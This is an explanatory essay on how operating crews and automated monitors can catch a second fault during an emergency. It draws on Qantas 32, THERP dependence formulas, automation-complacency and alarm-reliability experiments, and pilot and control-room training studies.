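On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart at about 7,000 feet, shortly after take-off from Singapore. Debris hit the left wing and the fuselage and damaged the electrical, hydraulic and other systems. The crew landed safely, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013).

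Five pilots were on the flight deck of an aircraft certified for two. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* lists them as the captain, first officer, second officer and two check captains, who are senior pilots qualified to assess others. They considered returning immediately or climbing, but decided to hold at their altitude while they worked through the aircraft's fault messages.

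The spare people let the crew collect information that the cockpit displays did not show. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage and the leaks and reported back, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. On the way, a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot showed him fuel leaking from the left wing in the tail camera picture on the entertainment system, according to NYCAviation. The crew later decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. It is unclear how much the camera picture influenced that decision.

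Qantas 32's safe landing with five pilots is hard to compare with the fatal crash at LaGuardia with two controllers, because the two teams had very different amounts of time. The pilots could fly a holding pattern while they investigated. At LaGuardia, 20 seconds passed between the clearance and the collision, and even an attentive third controller might have needed several of them to recognise the conflict and speak. HuffPost calls it unknowable whether fewer people would have brought Qantas 32 home. The flight is better evidence for sending someone to look from a different place than for having five pilots.

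The pilots could also stop taking on more work, an option small crews often overlook. An operation that can't spare someone to watch the rest of the system may still be able to pause its routine work, which gives whoever is left more time to look around.

### Smaller crews and several reactors

Few experiments on staffing levels directly measure what one extra person contributes. In *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (2000), Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau compared normal and reduced crews in simulators of a conventional plant and an advanced design. They measured the crews' performance, workload and understanding of the plant's state, and concluded that staffing should depend on the design, including how much of the work is automatic. Their measures were general and don't show how many more second anomalies a reduced crew would have caught with another person.

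Small modular reactors make the question more pressing, because some designs put several reactors under one crew. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan by NuScale, an American reactor company, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, without a separate shift technical advisor. The case for so few people depends on the reactors needing little operator action in an accident.

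A crew that runs more reactors will also face two problems at once more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reactor needs special attention 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. While a crew deals with one of 12 reactors, the chance that at least one of the other 11 also needs attention is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 per cent. With two reactors, it would be 1 per cent. Storms and grid failures can affect every reactor at once, which makes the true figure higher.

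O'Hara, Higgins and Pena (2012), in *Human-Performance Issues Related to the Design and Operation of Small Modular Reactors*, looked for lessons in other work where people supervise several things at once, including drone operation and remote intensive care. They were concerned, among other things, that an operator absorbed in one troubled unit would lose track of the rest. A sensible response is to hand either the healthy units or the troubled one to somebody else as soon as trouble starts. The handover takes time and can go wrong, so crews need to practise it.

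### Why a second watcher helps less than expected

Two people in the same emergency usually share some of the reasons for missing things. If each misses half of all second anomalies, both will therefore usually miss more than the quarter expected if their misses were independent.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has a simple way to allow for this. Let N be the second person's usual miss rate. THERP replaces it with a higher rate that applies when the first person has already missed the anomaly:

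- zero dependence: N
- low dependence: (1 + 19N) ÷ 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) ÷ 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) ÷ 2
- complete dependence: 1

The chance that both people miss the anomaly is the first person's miss rate multiplied by the second person's. For example, if N is 50 per cent and dependence is high, the second person's miss rate becomes 75 per cent, so the chance that both miss is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent.

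| Dependence | Both miss, if each misses 50% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 26% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 29% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | 37.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 50% | 10% | 1% |

All five formulas have the same form:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = d + (1 − d) × N

Here d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can read d as the probability that whatever made the first watcher miss an anomaly also makes the second miss it. Otherwise, the second watcher misses at the usual rate.

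Dependence between two watchers matters much more when both are good than when both are poor. If each misses half of all anomalies, moderate dependence raises the chance that both miss the same anomaly only from 25 to 29 per cent. If each misses one in a hundred, high dependence makes that chance about 50 times what it would be if they were independent. An analyst who multiplies two small miss rates together can therefore greatly underestimate how often both people will miss an anomaly.

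The values of d are judgements. Analysts choose a level by considering how close the two people are in time and place, how their tasks are related and how much stress they share. The handbook suggests high dependence between the operator at the controls and the assigned senior operator. For the shift technical advisor, it suggests low to moderate dependence in diagnosing major events, but high to complete dependence in detailed operations. It also gives no credit for the advisor until 15 minutes into the event, whereas the pump seals in the American simulator study overheated in under eight minutes.

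Adding more people doesn't solve the problem if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that a quarter of second anomalies are so well masked that everybody misses them, and that each person independently misses a third of the rest. One person then misses 50 per cent. Two people both miss 33 per cent, three all miss 28 per cent and five all miss just over 25 per cent, and no number of people can bring the rate below a quarter. The seven Halden crews whose indicator wrongly showed the relief valve closed had three people each, and all seven missed the five-minute limit.

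Experiments with pairs have been even less encouraging. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to point out a problem, the pairs were as likely to miss it as the people working alone. That matches complete dependence, but each member of a pair may instead have looked less carefully because the other was there, in which case the second watcher made the first one worse. THERP's formulas do not allow for this, since they leave the first person's miss rate unchanged.

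### What makes a watcher independent

Catching a second anomaly takes four steps: looking, noticing it, not blaming it on the first emergency, and acting in time. The conditions for independence come from asking what could make both people fail together at each step.

At the first two steps, the problem is usually the display. Two people who read the same false indicator will both be misled, and moving one of them to another screen doesn't help if it takes its data from the same sensor. The watcher needs a separate display, fed by different instruments where possible. On Qantas 32, the cabin windows and the tail camera served this purpose.

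Working on the response can make both people fail at the first three steps, because it leads them to look at the same panels and explain whatever they see in the same way. The watcher therefore needs to have no task in the response. "Help if they need you" is a bad instruction, because in a serious emergency the crew will need help within minutes. The watcher should also write down what seems to be wrong before hearing the crew's diagnosis.

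Completely isolating the watcher would be a mistake, though, because somebody who doesn't know that the crew has opened a valve will report the falling pressure as a new fault. The watcher needs a running record of the crew's actions, but not the crew's theory of the problem.

A watcher who has seen the problem still depends on the crew to listen, so the watcher needs the authority to interrupt anyone, including the person in charge. For the fastest dangers, the watcher also needs the authority to act without asking. The turret operator at LaGuardia heard "stop" but didn't know it was meant for him, so a warning should begin with the name of the person who has to act.

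In the invented example used earlier, the busy operator looks at the right display only half the time and so catches 36 per cent of second anomalies. A watcher with no other tasks looks nine times in ten and catches 66 per cent.

| Who is watching | Chance that at least one person catches it |
|---|---|
| One busy operator | 36% |
| Two busy operators, high dependence | 48% |
| Two busy operators, independent | 60% |
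| Busy operator and free watcher on the same display, high dependence | 57% |
| Busy operator and independent free watcher, but the crew acts on only half as many warnings | 57% |
| Busy operator and independent free watcher with authority to interrupt | 78% |

In this example, a watcher with no other duties who shares the crew's display, or whom the crew often ignores, helps no more than a second busy operator whose misses are independent of the first operator's. The extra salary buys a large improvement only when the watcher has no other duties and a separate display, and the crew usually listens.

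Many operations will find the second condition the hardest to meet. In a crew of two, a full-time watcher leaves only one person to handle the emergency, which may make it worse. Someone elsewhere can keep watch if they have their own data and a direct line to the crew. A machine can also serve as the second watcher, though like a person, it may rely on the same failed sensor as the crew.

A manager can estimate the dependence between two watchers from drills. Both people watch the same run, and each records what they have noticed before either speaks. Suppose that over 20 drills each person misses ten anomalies, and that they miss seven of the same ones. After the first person has missed an anomaly, the second misses it 70 per cent of the time, so

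d = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Seven shared misses out of ten is close to high dependence, but the sample is small. The exact 95 per cent interval is about 35 to 93 per cent, so the true figure could be anywhere from no dependence to nearly complete dependence. The seven shared misses are still worth examining one by one. If five of them involved a reading that both people took from the same screen, the next watcher needs a different screen.

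## Using automated monitors to watch for the second anomaly

A company that can't spare a person to watch the rest of the system can have software do it. Software doesn't become absorbed in the first emergency, and it can check every reading several times a second. But people still have to act on its alerts and notice when it stops working, and they often do both badly.

### Why people monitor automation poorly

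Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers often automate a plant because they think operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody could automate, including supervising the automation. She cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

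An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. People who have seen the alarm work for a long time won't check it effectively. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The runway warning system at LaGuardia gave no alert because it could not track the fire truck. It also gave no alert when the runway was clear, so controllers could not distinguish the two situations by the lack of an alert. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where necessary and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A monitor could do this by always displaying a list of the conditions it cannot currently assess.

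Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank starts to leak and its controller opens the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The level alarm won't sound until the leak exceeds what the valve can supply. A monitor that also tracks the valve's position could give a warning much earlier. This matters most in an emergency, when the first fault may already have pushed the controller near its limit.

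An operator who responds to an alert also needs time to understand it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Nobody has that time during an emergency, so an alert should include the recent trend and the readings that triggered it.

### The complacency experiments

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its reliability warrants because one trusts automation to watch it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a test for it in which 24 adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation: keeping a target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervising automation that watched four gauges.

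Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted from its normal position. The automation usually detected this and reset the gauge. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

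The two groups did not differ reliably in the first block. From the second block on, people with unvarying automation caught fewer of the faults the automation missed. Those with varying automation were catching more than 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the other group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the group used to unvarying automation improved but still didn't catch up.

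*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had three tasks, a gap in fault detection between constant and varying automation appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected the faults very efficiently whether or not the automation varied.

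People missed faults when other work competed for their attention and steady automation gave them a reason to neglect the gauges, so boredom with a quiet display doesn't fully explain the effect. An operator who supervises a monitor well on a quiet shift may stop doing so in an emergency.

The experimenters had told participants to focus on the other two tasks because the gauges were automated, but had also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following these instructions. But both groups had the same instructions, so this can't explain why one group caught more faults. That group also did not do measurably worse at the joystick or fuel tasks.

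The automation in the 1992 experiment missed either two or seven of 16 faults, and no plant would accept even the lower rate. The experiment found no difference between the two levels of reliability, but it had too few people to rule one out. Later research, reviewed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, suggests that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, though even with unreliable ones people detected fewer errors than when they did the task by hand. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) note in *Near-Perfect Automation* that researchers rarely test near-perfect systems, although people will rely on them in high-stakes work.

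The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

A monitor can give a false alarm when nothing is wrong, or miss a problem by staying silent. Researchers use *compliance* for how readily people act on an alert, and *reliance* for how little they check the readings themselves while the monitor is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

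In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots had to find and inspect targets while watching for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds. Some had no aid, and others had a sound that announced every failure. The remaining pilots had an aid that made either three false alarms and one miss, or three misses and one false alarm.

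| Aid | Failures caught while busy | First look at the gauges after an alert, while busy | Share of time on the gauges when not busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | – | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.5 seconds | 6% |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 16 seconds | 11% |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 4 seconds | 19% |

When the pilots weren't busy, all four groups caught every failure. While inspecting a target, pilots with either imperfect aid did worse than pilots with no aid. False alarms made pilots slow to look, and they then spent about another seven and a half seconds checking the gauges before they responded. Misses did not slow responses to alerts, but pilots whose aid missed failures checked the gauges more than pilots with no aid and detected no more failures. The percentages are rough because each group had about ten pilots.

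Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, separated false alarms from misses more sharply. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Over 80 trials, one aid gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while another missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert from the first aid, compared with 0.37 seconds for the second and 0.41 seconds for a perfect aid.

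The false alarms also hurt the students' tracking before any alert had sounded in a trial, evidently because the students kept checking the gauge. So false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm overall than misses, and suggest that this may be because people notice them more easily.

The difference in how easily people notice misses and false alarms is probably greater in a control room. The screen in this experiment flashed red or green after every trial, so students soon learned what the aid had missed. An operator may not learn about a miss for hours, while a false alarm at least gives them something to check. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports that 96 people overlooked automation's misses about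 two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and that they did worse under high workload.

These results don't justify a plant accepting any number of misses to avoid false alarms. Half the trials in the students' experiment contained a failure, and overlooking one had little consequence for them. A second anomaly is much rarer, and missing one can destroy the plant.

### How many alerts are real

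When anomalies are rare, even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alerts. Suppose a second anomaly is present in one of every 200 checks, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of anomalies but also alerts on 5 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong.

In 20,000 checks, 100 contain an anomaly, and the monitor alerts on 95 of them. It also alerts on 5 per cent of the other 19,900, which is 995 false alerts. Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts are real, or about 9 per cent. In general,

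share of alerts that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of checks with an anomaly, d is the detection rate and f is the false alert rate.

Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if a monitor never missed an anomaly, only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false alert rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the share to 49 per cent. Requiring a second test with the same error rates to agree before anyone hears an alert would raise it to 64 per cent, though detection would fall to 90 per cent. That assumes the two tests make their errors independently. If both use the same sensor, the gain could be much smaller.

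The monitor's silence is far more reliable than its alerts. Only five of the 18,910 silent checks, about one in 3,800, miss an anomaly. An operator is therefore right to doubt the alerts and rely on the silence, but will be slow to respond to the 95 alerts that flag real anomalies.

Vendors sometimes summarise a monitor's accuracy in one figure, which can be misleading. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) repeats a common rule that an aid less than 70 to 75 per cent reliable may be worse than none. That rule is reasonable for tasks where faults are common, but in the example above, a monitor that never alerted would be right on 99.5 per cent of checks. A buyer needs separate figures for the detection rate and the false alert rate, and both should come from records of emergencies as well as normal running.

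### Changing the threshold during an emergency

Many monitors calculate a score for how abnormal the readings are and alert when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also gives more false alerts. Wickens and colleagues report that designers have generally chosen a low threshold, which produces many more false alerts than misses.

An emergency changes the best setting in ways that pull in opposite directions. A second anomaly becomes more likely, since the first emergency can cause one, and this favours a lower threshold. But interrupting the crew also costs more, which favours a higher one. An alert is worth giving when

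chance of an anomaly × cost of missing it > chance of no anomaly × cost of a false alert

If the anomaly becomes ten times as likely and an interruption ten times as costly, the two changes roughly cancel out.

The first emergency also makes ordinary readings look strange. If anomalies rise from one check in 200 to one in 20 and the monitor performs as before, half its alerts are real. If the disturbance also raises the monitor's false alert rate from 5 to 30 per cent, only 14 per cent of its alerts are real. A monitor tested only during normal operation could therefore be least useful in an emergency, when the crew needs it.

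The next table leaves out this extra disturbance and shows the effect of moving the threshold when one check in 20 contains an anomaly. It assumes the scores with and without an anomaly follow bell curves of equal width. The crew's response rates are invented, but they fall as false alerts increase, as the pilots' did.

| Threshold | Monitor detects | False alert rate | Alerts that are real | Crew acts on a real alert in time | Anomalies caught |
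|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| High | 83% | 1% | 81% | 85% | 71% |

On these figures, the crew catches the most anomalies with the help of the monitor that misses the most. That monitor misses anomalies with low scores, which are likely to include the ones that most resemble the first emergency. Responding promptly to alerts can't recover these anomalies, because they never set one off.

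Using two thresholds can reduce the number of missed anomalies. The crew hears only the alerts that pass the high threshold, while a watcher with no part in the response also sees those that pass only the low one. If the watcher gets the crew to act in time on 80 per cent of the additional anomalies, the share caught rises from 71 to about 83 per cent. The watcher has to handle the extra false alerts, but it is much better for a free person to spend time on them than for a busy crew to do so.

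### Whether complacency explains an accident

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and accidents, object that terms such as complacency are labels that explain nothing. If an investigator writes that a crew missed a fault because it was complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault, the explanation only repeats the event. No finding could prove it wrong, and it gives the operation nothing to change except people's attitudes.

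According to Parasuraman and colleagues, NASA's aviation incident-reporting system once defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is fine. The objection applies well to this definition, because an analyst reading a pilot's account of an incident has no good way to measure self-satisfaction.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reply that such concepts are measurable and predict how people perform. The complacency experiments support them if "complacency" refers to behaviour. The experimenters predicted that people with unvarying automation would catch fewer faults, and the results could have proved them wrong. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also gives a usable definition of complacency: a person monitoring automation checks it less often than they should and performs worse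 as a result.

It is hard to choose a suitable rate of checking because somebody has to set it before knowing the outcome. In the drone experiment, pilots with the perfect aid caught everything while spending 6 per cent of their time on the gauges, compared with 13 per cent for pilots without an aid. If the aid had then failed, an investigator might have called the same behaviour complacent.

In the base-rate calculation, when one check in 200 contains an anomaly, about one silent check in 3,800 contains a missed one. If the emergency raises the rate to one in 20, about one silent check in 360 does, even if the monitor works as well as before. This makes the case for double-checking about ten times as strong during the emergency, when people have the least time for it. An observer can measure in a drill whether staff double-check more or less often.

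The evidence that people's stated trust predicts their behaviour is weaker. Muir and Moray's influential 1996 experiments studied trust and human intervention in a simulated process plant. In an online record of replications, FORRT's page *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, which obtained inconsistent results. This failure to replicate concerns trust and doesn't overturn the finding that busy people miss automation failures.

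Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators tasks with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow a prompt to use it when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier work in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less well.

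Dekker and Hollnagel are right about accident reports that infer complacency only because the operator missed something, but Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens have the stronger argument when researchers measure checking directly. Even then, too little checking may not be the cause, since the operator may have looked at the right reading and misunderstood it. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) carefully write of "apparent over-reliance".

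### Recent trials of operator support

Developers often test monitoring software on recorded or simulated faults. These tests can show whether an alert would have appeared, but not whether a busy crew would have acted on it. How crews would respond is still largely unknown, even after recent control-room studies with human participants.

The tube-rupture trial in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* has the strongest group of participants, since most were licensed operators. The researchers used the data to validate a model that estimates how well operators understand the plant's state. A future aid could use these estimates to warn that an operator has lost track of something, but the trial did not test such an aid.

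*ATIM* (2026) describes a model that predicts how long operators take to act. Students and experienced operators read written procedures and checked the corresponding values on a simulated control-room screen. A good prediction would help set the checking intervals on a watch list, because the response time has to fit within the time to harm. It would not show that any aid makes the response faster.

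*AutoGraph* (2025) goes further by automating the steps of control-room procedures. The demonstration used a full-scope simulator of a two-reactor plant. Six graduate students took part under deliberate time pressure after training on the simulator. This suggests that the software can work with a realistic interface, but provides very little evidence of how a licensed crew would supervise it when something else goes wrong.

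*Managing the unexpected* has the most useful design for testing an aid. It compared four groups of 23 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, from one whose alarms were not reduced or prioritised to one that had an AI decision-support system. Most were chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25. Testing students can show that a display is confusing, but they haven't spent years learning which of a plant's alarms to ignore.

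None of these trials compared licensed crews with and without an aid when a second fault appeared during an emergency. A buyer should ask for that comparison, using the same second fault in a quiet run and an emergency run. In at least one emergency run, the aid should miss a fault after working perfectly for a long time. Otherwise the trial would measure the benefit of the aid's successes but not the harm from crews relying on it.

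Automation can also handle part of the first emergency, giving the person more time to look around. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled studies of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. In industrial settings, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people responded faster to gauge faults when automation handled the joystick or the fuel, though the benefit faded with practice.

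But people find it harder to notice a fault in a task once they hand it over to automation. In the same experiment, people who supervised an automated task reported only 25 to 50 per cent of its small deviations. If automation is controlling the reactor's pressure while the crew deals with a steam leak, somebody still needs to read the pressure on a schedule.

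## Training crews and testing them with unexpected faults

A crew can practise reading the reactor pressure on schedule while dealing with a steam leak, but only if its drills include more than one problem. Flying's opinion piece *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?* argues that airlines usually train pilots on one emergency at a time, although real emergencies such as Southwest Flight 1380 can involve several failures. Controlled evidence on training for a second fault is thin, but it is good enough to prefer some methods to others.

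### Practising with varied faults

Landman (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, had 20 airline pilots practise for about half an hour in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Each pilot flew 14 short runs, each with a single engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots repeated the same failures in blocks and knew what was coming. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with varied timing, wind and failed side, and the instructor at first told them only that something would go wrong.

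In the main test, one engine lost most of its power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Of the ten with predictable practice, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air. None of the pilots had practised the two failures together, so the result is encouraging for crews who can't rehearse every combination.

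However, varied practice improved how pilots responded to the faults without helping them notice the faults sooner. Pilots who correctly named the engine failure took about 22 seconds after varied practice and 20 after predictable practice. Neither failure was masked, and both made the aircraft harder to fly, which a pilot can hardly ignore.

The benefit also appeared only on the kind of problem the pilots had practised. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted below the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify this, and the others took 136. With nine pilots in each group, the true effect of varied practice could be anything from 15 seconds slower to about 50 seconds faster. The study therefore doesn't establish a general benefit or rule one out.

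Shortly before this study came out, PsyPost (2018) quoted Landman as saying it was unclear whether, and how much, trainers need to surprise pilots or put them under stress. The experiment doesn't settle that, because it changed variety and unpredictability together. It also tested everyone straight after practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.

In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) reviewed 19 training techniques for the NRC. Spreading practice over several days helps people retain what they learn. Varying the setting does too, though it slows learning at first. With enough repetition, people can do some simple tasks with almost no mental effort, but they may do them worse when combining them with other work. So a sensible order is to practise each fault alone, repeat the simple parts (such as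 opening the right page) until they are routine, and then practise with two faults at once. Some drills should have no second fault, or crews will learn to expect one every time.

### Pausing to review the whole system

A scheduled pause makes people look away from the first emergency even if nothing has drawn their attention elsewhere. The nearest controlled test is of a pause that pilots made after a surprise. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a procedure called COOL:

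1. Calm down: breathe, sit up and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. Observe: read out the basic instruments before trying to explain anything.
3. Outline: consider what does and doesn't make sense, and form a diagnosis.
4. Lead: make a plan and carry it out.

Another 12 pilots practised the same failures without the procedure. All 24 then flew four scenarios alone, and the experimenters scored them against criteria chosen with a test pilot.

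| Average share of criteria met | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The pause improved planning but interfered with flying. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail and the nose pitched up violently. Usable recordings exist for eight pilots who used the procedure and let the nose rise too far. Five of them began reading out instruments before they had recovered, even though the experimenters had told everyone to fly the aircraft first.

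In a scenario with a wing-flap fault, 11 of the 12 pilots without the procedure kept their speed above the safe minimum, compared with 7 of the 12 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a general review helps pilots catch every kind of second anomaly.

Landman and colleagues also found that most pilots without the procedure called out some readings anyway, but very few, and those related closely to the failure they were handling. A review therefore needs a fixed list of readings, so that pilots check more than these. Some of the pilots suggested that in a crew of two, only the pilot monitoring should call out the readings. That would probably avoid much of the harm to flying, though the experiment tested only pilots flying alone.

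A control-room crew could hold its first review as soon as it has finished the immediate actions, and another every few minutes after that. Somebody who isn't operating the controls would read aloud each item on the watch list and its value. The list must be short because everyone has to stop and listen.

### Questioning a single explanation

A short course probably won't stop people from blaming everything on the first emergency. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that a general warning about bias is unlikely to work. They describe several attempts to train people out of biases in their decisions. Some reduced the biases modestly, others had no effect, and even the successful training rarely carried over to other kinds of decision.

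The COOL results are consistent with this. The third step was to consider what did and didn't make sense, yet the two groups did equally well at diagnosis. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved, and questioning an explanation is of little use to pilots who can't think of another. Most blamed the elevator or the pitch trim, which are more familiar causes of the same behaviour.

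Training should therefore use the plant's own faults and readings. Partway through a drill, the instructor can stop the simulator and have each person list the abnormal signs and mark those the diagnosed fault would produce. For example, a crew dealing with a steam-line break would have to explain why one steam generator keeps filling. The instructor then shows which second faults would account for the unexplained signs and which reading would distinguish between them. Trainers can score this exercise, but nobody seems to have tested whether crews who do it miss fewer second anomalies.

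A crew can also respond well to a fault it hasn't diagnosed correctly. Pilots with the procedure more often configured the aircraft early or flew higher after the cargo shift, which gave them more room to recover if the nose rose again.

### Crew training and handing over the watch

*Crew resource management*, which began as cockpit resource management, trains people to communicate, divide work and challenge one another. Mumaw and colleagues describe a full programme as seminars on the basic ideas, realistic simulator flights with a videotaped debriefing, and repeat sessions every few months.

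In early studies, crews with at least one trained member performed better than crews with none. If the keenest pilots took the training first, this is weak evidence that the training caused the difference. Mumaw and colleagues also cite a 1992 review that found no conclusive evidence that the simulator flights changed how crews performed, although crews liked them. None of this work measured whether crews noticed a second anomaly. The review also criticises some programmes for defining teamwork vaguely, since an instructor can't reliably grade "good communication".

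A spoken handover of the watch is specific enough to grade. Before the person watching the seals turns to another job, they say who is taking over, what the last reading was, which way the readings are moving, and when the next one is due. The new watcher repeats this back. If nobody is free to take over, the crew at least knows that the seals are unwatched.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether such handovers prevent misses. The case for them is based on accidents like Flight 401, where nobody was assigned to watch the altitude. An instructor can check for this gap by stopping a drill and asking each person to write down who is watching each item on the list. If two people each name the other for an item, nobody is watching it.

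### Learning from a miss

Some people, but not all, watch more carefully after discovering that they have missed something obvious. In the NASA landing experiment, Kennedy and colleagues compared each person's two landings. Of the 42 people who missed the truck on the first landing, 15 reported the light aircraft on the second and 27 missed it. Of the 18 who reported the truck, three missed the aircraft.

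Among those who missed the truck, 8 of the 17 people with full automation noticed the aircraft, compared with 2 of the 15 who flew by hand. The people with full automation also rated the second landing as more effortful, which suggests that they had used their spare attention. Showing overloaded operators their mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for reducing their workload.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The truck always came before the aircraft, so more people may have noticed the aircraft because it was easier to notice. Kennedy's later rescoring also reduced the number who had missed the truck to 24. Both surprises appeared at the runway during the same kind of landing, so the experiment doesn't show that people would become better at noticing a fault on a different display.

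### Interrupting the display that holds attention

If training doesn't stop operators from fixating on one display, designers can have the system briefly replace that display with a message. In an experiment with people supervising a ground robot, 8 of 12 participants without this help fixated on one problem and neglected the alarms that would have explained it. With the help, 10 of 11 made appropriate decisions.

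A milder version leaves the display visible. *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested an orange-red flash that covered the whole screen for 0.3 seconds at 15 per cent opacity. The 22 air traffic controllers who used it received no explanation beforehand. They reacted faster with the flash, and the half who understood its purpose detected 91.7 per cent of the alerts. That half may also have been more alert to begin with, but explaining the flash in training takes so little effort that there is no reason not to do it.

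Interrupting people can make them worse at their main task. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* reports that two intrusive designs had this effect on controllers, while a simpler animated box caught their attention without measurably harming their performance. Removing a display should therefore be a last resort, and should never be done to a reading that someone needs from second to second. Removing a display also works only if software has already detected the second anomaly, so it doesn't help when the indicator for that anomaly has failed.

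### A test with four conditions

An operation has to introduce a second anomaly to find out whether a crew would catch it. A single drill with two faults measures how often the second is missed but doesn't show why, because the crew might have missed the same sign when there was no emergency. Testing crews under four conditions distinguishes between the possible causes.

| Condition | What it measures |
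|---|---|
| Neither event | How often crews report the second anomaly when nothing is wrong |
| First emergency only | How well crews handle it alone, and how often they wrongly report a second anomaly |
| Second anomaly only | Whether crews detect it when nothing competes for attention |
| Both | Whether crews still detect it, and whether it disrupts their handling of the first emergency |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 crews face each of four conditions and the second anomaly is a loss of seal cooling. No crew reports the loss when neither it nor the first emergency happens, 4 report it during the emergency alone, 19 when the loss happens alone, and 13 when both happen. Judged by the last two figures alone, the emergency reduces detection by 30 percentage points. But some of those 13 crews may have been guessing, since 4 crews reported a loss that hadn't happened. Without the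 emergency, a real loss raises the share of crews reporting it by 95 points (from 0 to 95 per cent). During the emergency, it raises the share by only 45 points (from 20 to 65 per cent).

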